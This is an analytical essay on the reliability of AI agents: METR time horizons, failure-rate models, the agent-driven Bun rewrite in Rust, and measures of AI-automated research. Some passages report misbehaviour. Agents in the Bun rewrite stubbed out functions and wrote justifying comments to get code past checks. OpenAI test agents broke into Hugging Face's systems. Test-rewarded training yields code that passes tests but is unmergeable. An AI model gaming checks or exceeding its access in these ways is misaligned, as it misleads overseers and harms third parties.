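Ord then converts these ratios into waiting times. A factor of three is 1.6 doublings, so at the seven-month doubling time METR had just published, agents should reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about a year after they reach 50%. They should reach 99% about four years after they reach 50%, and each further nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) should take roughly two more years. None of the writers of 2011 to 2019 tried to quantify this reliability lag.

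### The prediction and the measured pairs

METR's published horizons can be used to test the predicted ratio, provided both figures in each pair come from the same set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a new task set and changed some models' horizons far more than others', so all the pairs below come from the old set. Ord gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a forum post in *tdko's Shortform* relays those for o3 and GPT-5, and The Decoder reported those for Opus 4.5.

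| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate | 80% horizon measured | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |

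The predicted ratio is 3.1 in every row. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio is reasonably close, but Opus 4.5's is more than three times the prediction. The Opus 4.5 result is also the noisiest. METR's announcement, quoted in the forum discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, gave a confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for the 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon were at the bottom of that range and the 80% figure stayed the same, the ratio would be 4.

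Noise is probably not the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.6 shows a similar gap on the newer tasks. Its time horizon is about 12 hours at 50% success and a little over one hour at 80%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) attributes part of the gap to the logistic curve used to estimate the horizons. The curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few odd failures there flatten it, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. When METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had improved. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, which reduced the ratio between the two horizons to a little over four.

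A ratio between four and six is therefore more believable than a ratio of eleven. Every model in the table still has a ratio above 3.1, so the idea that all tasks carry the same risk per minute is wrong in some way.

### Failures that cluster

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 20 hours on the rest. Its success rate falls to 80% at 21 minutes, because by then it has failed many of the hard tasks. It falls to 50% only at nearly two hours, because the easy tasks keep the average up. The ratio of the two times is 5.5, the same as GPT-5's, although the failure rate on each task is constant. We should see a wide gap between the 50% and 80% horizons if failures cluster in particular tasks instead of occurring at random.

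Repeated runs support this. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian in which the agent always succeeded or always failed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs. They would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. Some of that spread in difficulty must be error in the human times, since METR found that one person's time on a task can easily be off by a factor of three in either direction.

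The meaning of an 80% horizon therefore depends on which tasks the user picks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculates 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only 48 seconds for a task chosen at random, because the hardest tasks lower the success rate. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar method had given him 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent models. The estimates differ widely even though they are based on much the same data.

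When failures cluster on particular tasks, a user who can learn which tasks those are benefits, but retrying helps less. If an agent has an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt at any task, four attempts will include at least one success 94% of the time, and a user with a good test can identify it. If the agent instead always fails the same half of the tasks and succeeds on the rest, four attempts still complete only 50% of them.

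### Whether the risk falls as the agent works

Ord changed his mind about the constant failure rate in February 2026, after a reanalysis by Hamilton (2026). Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers and doctors use for survival times:

*S*(*t*) = e^(−(*t*/*λ*)^*κ*)

Here *λ* sets the timescale and *κ* sets how the risk of failure changes as the task continues. A *κ* of 1 gives Ord's constant rate, a lower value means the risk falls, and a higher value means it rises. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. He concluded that agents become less likely to fail once they get through the early part of a task, though this effect is weaker than in people.

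Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this and put *κ* at around 0.6 for most agents. The 80% horizon is then between a sixth and a seventh of the 50% horizon, which is closer to the measured pairs. But the 99% horizon shrinks from a seventieth of the 50% horizon to less than a thousandth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 37 seconds. METR's logistic curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull and implies a 99% horizon about twenty times longer, so Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

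The risk may also appear to fall even if no agent improves during a task. In the example with two kinds of task, agents fail the hard ones early, so the remaining tasks are mostly easy and the average risk drops. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that a curve of success against task length can't distinguish the two explanations, however much data it includes.

Under some assumptions, repeated runs can show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If each task has its own constant failure rate, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task, because the total exposure to risk is the same. If pairs of runs do worse than that, the risk falls within tasks, and if they do better, it rises. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model in METR's data. Five leading models showed signs of a rising risk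 on the older tasks. On the newer tasks, those signs disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

This reanalysis assumes that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a two-hour task, which METR's data can't confirm. It still casts doubt on Hamilton's more optimistic reading, because differences between tasks can explain the wide ratios even if agents don't become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

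### Small gains and repairs

The arithmetic that makes long tasks look hopeless also makes improvement look easy. Sinha and colleagues turn it round to ask how many steps an agent can complete at a success rate *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

With *s* at 50%, an agent that is 99% accurate per step can handle a task of 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate can handle 693. This gain of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a test of short questions, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon, so horizons can grow exponentially while accuracy per step rises slowly towards 100%.

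Correcting mistakes has the same effect as making fewer of them. If an agent makes a mistake on 5% of steps but corrects nine in ten of them, only 0.5% of steps leave an uncorrected mistake, and its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 90%. Newer models are less likely to keep repeating failed actions, which suggests that they correct more of their mistakes, though Kwa and colleagues still saw agents struggle where the environment gave no clear feedback. Correcting mistakes may also explain part of people's advantage on long tasks. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord notes that combining results from people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

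Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out long tasks, separately from how well they plan or what they know. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models tested, was less than 50% likely to have made no errors by turn 15.

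Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, which contradicts the assumption that it stays constant. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong totals, then checked whether the model did the next addition correctly from the last recorded total. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Larger models handled long records better, but not records full of mistakes. A model trained to continue text seems to treat its own errors as a pattern to follow, which may be part of why Auto-GPT got stuck in loops.

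Reasoning models did not have this problem. Versions of Qwen3 trained to think before answering were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier total was wrong as when all were right. The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% success. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, those results would imply about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 2,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.

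Adding up a list is much simpler than real work, and a model could in principle do many of the additions in parallel. But the experiment weakens LeCun's argument in the case where it is strongest, long chains of small steps with no outside help. The error rate per step varied within a run, and training the models to reason reduced it enormously, so it isn't fixed by the way these models generate text.

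### Reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues, a Princeton group that includes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, got less encouraging results in 2026. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA and on 26 τ-bench tasks, in which an agent changes or cancels bookings for simulated airline customers. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the data format and made tools fail at random.

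Over those 24 months accuracy rose substantially, but the overall reliability score improved only a little. That improvement was moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA, whose questions take people minutes. Agents usually chose the same kinds of action on every run but in a different order. They handled broken tools well, yet many did worse when someone rephrased the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

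Agents' stated confidence came closer, on average, to their actual accuracy. On GAIA, though, it became no better a guide to which answers were right and which were wrong, which users need to know to decide what to check. Violations of the airline's rules became rarer, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The consistency score can stay flat even when agents improve greatly, because it depends on (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate on each task. An agent that goes from succeeding 20% of the time on every task to succeeding 80% of the time scores 0.36 both before and after. The study also used only two sets of tasks and one scaffold for each. It still shows that higher accuracy had not made agents predictable, even on short tasks.

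### A ratio measured in months

If the 50% horizon is always *r* times the 80% horizon, and both double every *d* days, the lag between agents reaching 50% and 80% success on tasks of a given length is *d* × log₂ *r* days. Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six and a doubling time of about 207 days, which give a lag of 14 to 18 months. With the shorter doubling time of 131 days, the lag is 9 to 11 months.

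Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour in February 2025. A year later, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. METR reports that fitting other reasonable curves could as much as double recent 80% horizons, in which case agents reached a one-hour 80% horizon somewhat earlier.

Most of the apparent widening of the ratio during 2025 in the table of measured pairs is probably an artefact, because METR's comparison of curves, like Nguyen and Fithian's, favoured a single slope for all models, which keeps the ratio fixed. A real widening would lengthen the lag.

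The ratio between the two horizons is roughly constant, so the lag at 80%, measured in months, depends on the pace of progress. The lag shortened when horizons began to double faster, and it would lengthen again if doubling slowed. The gap between the horizons in hours of work grows with every doubling.

There is no measured ratio between the 50% and 99% horizons, so the lag between them has to be estimated. If horizons double every 131 days, Ord's original factor of 70 gives a lag of a little over two years, while a Weibull curve with *κ* at 0.6 gives more than three and a half. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons.

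## 2026: agents given days of work

In 2026 programmers got agents to finish jobs of 500 hours and more, even though an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a constant failure rate should complete a 500-hour job less than once in a trillion attempts. They divided each job into small pieces, gave the pieces to many agents at once and checked the results, so that no agent had to go long without a correction. This worked very well for some kinds of programming. In most other businesses, the use of agents grew much more slowly than the best examples suggest.

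### Translating Bun in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how agents using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated all 535,496 lines of Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust between 3 and 14 May. Bun runs software written in JavaScript, and Anthropic's Claude Code depends on it. Zig leaves the programmer to decide when each piece of memory can be reused, and mistakes over this caused many crashes and memory leaks in Bun. Rust rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run.

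Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the same work. He says he would never have asked them to, because Bun would have gone a year without fixes or new features. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had an interest in a good result.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then went through the code and recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, information needed to write the Rust version. After a trial on three files, Sumner started on the rest. He used about 50 workflows in all, each a loop that assigned one kind of task to agents. These were close to workflows as defined in Anthropic's guide to agents, since the order of the steps was fixed, though the agents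 chose their own actions within each step.

| Stage | One agent's share | What checked the result |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | One of 1,448 files | Two reviewing agents, who compared it with the Zig original and the guide |
| Compiling | Some of the roughly 16,000 errors, grouped by part of the program | The compiler and two reviewing agents |
| First runs | One crash in one of Bun's commands | Running the command, and two reviewing agents |
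| Testing | One failing test file | Bun's existing tests and two reviewing agents |

In each loop, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults and a fourth corrected them. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours. None of the code worked until those errors were fixed. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

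The reviewing agents saw the proposed change but none of the reasoning behind it, and they were instructed to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code handed a pipe (a channel for passing data between programs) to a library that would close it a moment later. The code then immediately freed the pipe's memory, so the library would have used memory that no longer belonged to the pipe and freed it a second time. The code compiled, but a reviewing agent caught the error, and the fix took one line.

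Bun's own tests were the more important check. They were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they ran unchanged on the new version. The Linux suite had 60,624 tests that made almost 1.4 million comparisons, and Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests to get the new version to pass. The old program also served as a complete description of what the new one should do. An engineer who asks agents for a new product starts without existing tests or such a description.

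### What the supervising engineer did

Sumner chose the language, decided to translate everything at once, and spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output. When something went wrong, he usually changed the agents' instructions and left the code to them. About two minutes into the main run, for example, agents sharing one copy of the project began undoing each other's unsaved work. Sumner banned the commands responsible and later split the agents between four copies. At the compiling stage, agents replaced some functions with empty ones instead of fixing them, and wrote long comments to justify other workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

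Before merging more than a million lines of changes, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried the program himself and compared a lot of the Rust with the original Zig. He could not have read all the changes carefully. This comes close to the fourth threshold for arrival, real work handed over without checking each step, because Sumner left the individual steps to agents and tests and checked that those were working. But he was an expert on this program and gave the job nearly his full attention, so his experience is weak evidence that an ordinary customer could delegate as much.

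By July users and developers had found 19 faults that the translation introduced, all of which have since been repaired. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, a check called `assert` always runs the expression inside it, whereas Rust leaves `debug_assert!` and everything inside it out of the version that users receive. One such expression did work that Bun's development server needed, so automatic reloading broke for some users but worked for developers. Another fault came from a placeholder that an agent had left for a later stage. It reduced the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

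The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig release. Claude Code has used it since 17 June, and Willison confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy. The computing cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers, probably much less than three experienced engineers cost for a year.

### Many agents at once

At the peak, 64 agents were working on Bun at the same time. Working around the clock for 11 days, that many agents would put in about 17,000 hours, compared with about 6,000 for three engineers working a normal year. The agents' actual total was lower because the work came in bursts and a slow disk sometimes froze the machine. Still, the comparison shows that the agents could have finished this quickly without each being faster than an engineer, because there were far more of them and they worked at night.

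Suppose a job has 1,000 separate pieces that each take an agent an hour. The agent gets each piece right 90% of the time, and a reliable test finds the failures. The first round leaves about 100 pieces to redo, the second about 10 and the third about one, so the job takes roughly 1,111 attempts. One agent would need about 46 days, while 64 agents would need between 17 and 20 hours. Without a test, the chance that an agent would get all 1,000 pieces right is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in 10⁴⁵.

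The test makes this job possible, and the extra agents speed it up. No agent does more than an hour's work at a stretch, so by METR's definition the job is still a one-hour task. Two customers using the same model, with the same time horizon, could get very different amounts of work from it depending on how well they can divide a job and how much they can spend.

The calculation assumes that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. If an agent always fails on certain pieces, someone has to change the instructions or do those pieces by hand, as Sumner's supervision illustrates. The calculation also assumes that the pieces are independent. When Sumner split Bun into about 100 parts, he found that many depended on each other in circles, and agents had to reorganise the code before the parallel work could continue.

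Researchers at AI companies adopted the same way of working. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation had reached 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June agents had still contributed less effort than people. A growing number of researchers ran four or more agents at once. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the median was $2,400 in October and the 90th percentile was $23,000.

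These figures measure effort and spending, which both rise even when an agent works all night on a bad idea. People also have to choose the tasks and judge the results. As agents take over the other work, these human steps take up a larger share of a project's time, an effect Gwern described with Amdahl's law. For this reason, OpenAI expects hard-to-automate tasks, and possibly a shortage of computing power, to limit its progress.

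### What the laboratories counted as AI's share

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code accepted into the company's shared software in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The figure includes both functions that a person specified line by line and functions that Claude planned alone.

Anthropic also reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding took up half of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, the whole job would be only 1.8 times faster. Thomas Kwa (2026), who led METR's original time-horizon study, tried several standard economic models, and in all of them a researcher's total output more than doubled. He assumed that the code was no wordier than before and that each line was worth as much, which is doubtful when a model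 writes most of it. Kwa presents the result as his own opinion and says others at METR disagree.

Anthropic also measures the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", which it put at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Luisa Rodriguez explains on the 80,000 Hours podcast that leading a piece of work here means doing it more or less from end to end while people supervise. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the measure depends on ratings from the systems it describes.

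In September OpenAI announced that it had met its own goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no success rate, and OpenAI's agents were still failing at more than half of much shorter tasks. People continued to set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

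These measures can't be compared with one another. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) had warned in March that the data then available, mostly scores on capability tests, might not reflect how much research AI was doing. It proposed alternatives such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. OpenAI's figures for spending per researcher are a step towards that measure, though they leave out salaries.

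The two companies used their systems as extra programmers, not just as advisers, which settled one of Tallinn and Karnofsky's 2011 disagreements in Tallinn's favour. These models may not be the AGI that either man had in mind, but their developers let them change the code, including the software that runs Claude Code.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

If agents were doing so much of the work, Anthropic's models should have been improving faster. METR examined this from 12 August to 29 October, with access to the company's internal data and about 15 interviews with staff, and published its report on 5 November. According to the Indian Express, the main result was that scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many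 benchmarks into one number.

Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. On a simple reading, Anthropic was making an extra year of progress each year, about ten months of it due to AI.

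Researchers mostly used Claude as an assistant, and METR heard little about research Claude had done entirely alone. In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Kwa's warning about code also applies here.

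Outsiders can't check most of the argument, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

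Ord has made the best-known objection to the part that remains public. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such a run can produce a single jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that, after allowing for one such jump in the scores, the underlying rate is only about 1.4 times the old one. That is outside METR's confidence interval, which doesn't cover this kind of disagreement, but inside the wider range METR thought plausible.

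If progress made a single jump, later models' scores should rise at the old rate from a higher starting point, but if it accelerated, they should keep pulling away from the old trend. Anthropic gave METR the scores of three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the single-jump reading was defensible for public models but fails once these three are included. Including them is also why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model, Haiku 5.5. Three models over a few months are too few to rule out Ord's figure.

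METR listed other reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement elsewhere, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models rather than its own earlier ones, perhaps because it was catching up. Still, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic says in the latest filing for its stock-market launch that it has now crossed its own threshold of two years' progress in one.

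This result suggests that agents had begun to affect the pace of their own progress. Forecasts that extend a past doubling time assume that whatever drove the trend will keep growing as it did. METR found no clear obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident and changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

### Office work and ordinary firms

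By early 2026, computer-use agents had reached the human score on the original OSWorld. In June, agents fully completed 20.6% of tasks on its harder successor, OSWorld 2.0. Later results that include partial credit can't be compared with this figure. An agent that did nine of the ten parts of every task correctly would score 90% with partial credit and zero for full completion. A customer who needed the tenth part would have to find out what was missing.

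The same problem affects tests of professional work. OpenAI announced that its newest model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that this lead was in partial-credit scores. OpenAI's model was also scored on all 122 tasks, while Claude was scored on only 113.

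In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40% of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. Firms can benefit from agents before their accounts show it, but the survey is little evidence that agents had transformed business.

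The US Census Bureau surveys businesses of every size and asks about AI in general, which includes chatbots. The share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same question, according to figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. The share using agents must be smaller. By this measure, most American firms had not adopted even the AI tools of 2022 by the time OpenAI's researchers were each running several agents.

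### The pauses of August and September

Companies also chose to slow down in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning while it improved security and monitoring. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer. In late September, after another incident, OpenAI halted further training of its most capable models, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October.

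OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Customers therefore waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new flagship than OpenAI had planned. If time horizons double every 131 days, even seven weeks is little more than a third of the doubling time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. A customer with a fixed budget could therefore run about three times as many agents.

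The pauses may have delayed later models by more than this, since a training run that starts late affects products many months afterwards. But Anthropic's summer pause fell in the same year that METR found progress was nearly twice as fast as before.

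## How reliable agents are on real work

Agents could translate Bun in eleven days because its tests and an engineer who knew the program well caught their mistakes. Most employers have weaker tests and less time to check an agent's work. They also pay people to explain jobs to agents and repair the results, and METR's time horizons leave out that time. Since 2025, several groups have measured how agents do under these conditions and found success rates well below what benchmarks would suggest. The size of the gap depends on whose working time is used for comparison.

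### Experienced developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for about five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks from their projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which averaged about two hours each. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

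The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of roughly 2% to 39%. They had predicted AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. Their error is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up, including the factor of 12 that Anthropic's employees gave METR in 2026.

The developers knew their projects well, so they had less to gain from help than newcomers, and they accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions. More than half of the developers had never used Cursor before, an objection that a METR talk published by AI Engineer discusses. The trial also measured people working with AI, so it provides no success rate for an agent working alone.

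METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, it estimated that AI made the returning developers 18% faster, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower, and the new developers 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Because both intervals include zero, AI may not have sped up either group.

METR's trouble running this trial is more informative than the estimates. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those were presumably the tasks where AI helped most, so the trial probably understates the benefit. METR thought AI was likely helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it could not say how much more and decided to redesign the experiment.

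### Code that passes its tests

A fix that passes SWE-bench's tests may still not satisfy the project's maintainers, who also want readable code, documentation and new tests. In August 2025 METR reported on giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests about 38% of the time, but none of the changes METR examined was ready to merge into the project's shared code. Typical faults were missing documentation, too few new tests and poor formatting.

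In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues (2026) had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. They also approved only 68% of the original human repairs, all of which had been merged at the time. After adjusting for this, the researchers still found that approval rates for the AI-written changes were about 24 percentage points below the test scores.

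Reinforcement learning that rewards passing tests would produce a gap like this, because a clear repair earns the same reward as a messy one. The agents also couldn't revise their work after criticism, as human contributors usually can. A change that isn't ready to merge may need only half an hour of tidying, so it can still save time. But somebody has to read it first, and whether agents have reached the fourth threshold for arrival (real work handed over without checking each step) depends on how much of that reading people can safely skip.

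### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, released by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety in October 2025, tested agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. The median project had taken a person about 11.5 hours. The work ranged from product design and game development to data analysis and scientific writing (Jones 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). Judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept each result. The best agent, Manus, met that standard on six of the 240 projects (2.5%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro met it on 0.8%.

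METR's curve would have predicted far better results. GPT-5, released two months earlier, had a 50% horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes. With the slope used earlier for illustration (*β* = 0.6), an agent with that horizon should complete about 27% of tasks that take 11.5 hours. The comparison shows that a horizon measured on software can greatly overstate how well an agent does other work. It isn't a fair test of the curve, because METR's tasks are nearly all about software and many of the freelance projects involved drawings, video or three-dimensional models.

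A score of 2.5% is also weak evidence about reliability lag, because the lag concerns work that an agent can sometimes do, and agents could do almost none of these projects. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Jones that he expected people and AI together to do better than either alone at first, but AI alone to be more efficient eventually, "as with chess", the example Gwern had used in 2016.

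Jones also describes a survey of 1,150 American workers by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab. Forty per cent had, in the previous month, received low-quality AI-generated work that they or a colleague had to redo. The organisations estimated the cost at $9 million a year for a workforce of 10,000. The survey covered AI-generated work of any kind, much of it presumably from chatbots, but agents can also leave colleagues to do the checking.

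### What OpenAI's researchers could hand over

The most detailed record of agents at work is a September 2026 report from OpenAI. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its researchers' agents had succeeded and to estimate how long a person would have needed. It included only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine. This may have raised the success rates, because vague requests probably lead to unclear outcomes more often than precise ones do.

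The November report used an updated method and counted successes without human help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates also varied widely by kind of work. In the table, the figure for launching training runs comes from OpenAI, and the others were reported by EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), TechRadar and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows cover broad categories and others cover single kinds of task.

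| Kind of work, August to October 2026 | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

The four kinds of work at the top mostly end with information for a person to read, while the four at the bottom require the agent to build or start something that has to work. In Karnofsky's terms, OpenAI's agents were considerably better at a tool's job than at an agent's, even though they chose their own steps in both. Task length may differ between the rows, which would exaggerate the contrast.

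The order is slightly surprising, because coding agents had improved first and two of the weakest categories consist largely of writing code. Software that serves a model to millions of users has to be fast as well as correct, and it has to work with many other systems that the agent can't see all at once. Tests that cover all these requirements are much harder to write than a test for a single fault.

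Researchers also got more from their agents than the unaided success rate shows. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. If that proportion still held in October, when agents completed 35% of such tasks alone, they would have completed more than 70% in total, with or without help. This estimate is rough because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports. The amount of help also varies, since an intervention may be a one-sentence correction or an hour of debugging.

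According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer who used a model from 2024. Some of OpenAI's researchers still complained of "AI slop" that needed close review before anyone ran it at scale. These opinions are consistent, because an agent that fails half the time can be worth having if its attempts are cheap, though a competent person must keep checking the results.

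Agents look worse when they are judged as employees. Epoch AI tested models in 2026 against the standard it would expect of an employee, and none met it. METR's staff had also been unimpressed by the models' designs for evaluations. Models can improve steadily while still falling short of a single pass mark, so such results are better evidence of whether agents can replace someone than of how fast they are improving.

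### When a person becomes cheaper

An agent's success rate doesn't account for cost, though a failed attempt matters less at $5 than at $5,000. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed measuring the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people start to get more improvement for the money than AI agents do.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. An earlier post by METR (2026) had explained that such contests are attractive because the long record of human entries gives a rough idea of what progress costs, and because agents can compete under similar conditions. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024, in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the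 effort behind each step. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of work for each further 1% of speed, including a lot of time spent on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500.

Suppose an agent spends $1,000 to achieve a 1% gain that would cost a person $2,500. The agent then runs short of ideas, and by the time it has spent $3,300, it has gained only 1.32% in total. A person would also need $3,300 to gain 1.32%, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,300.

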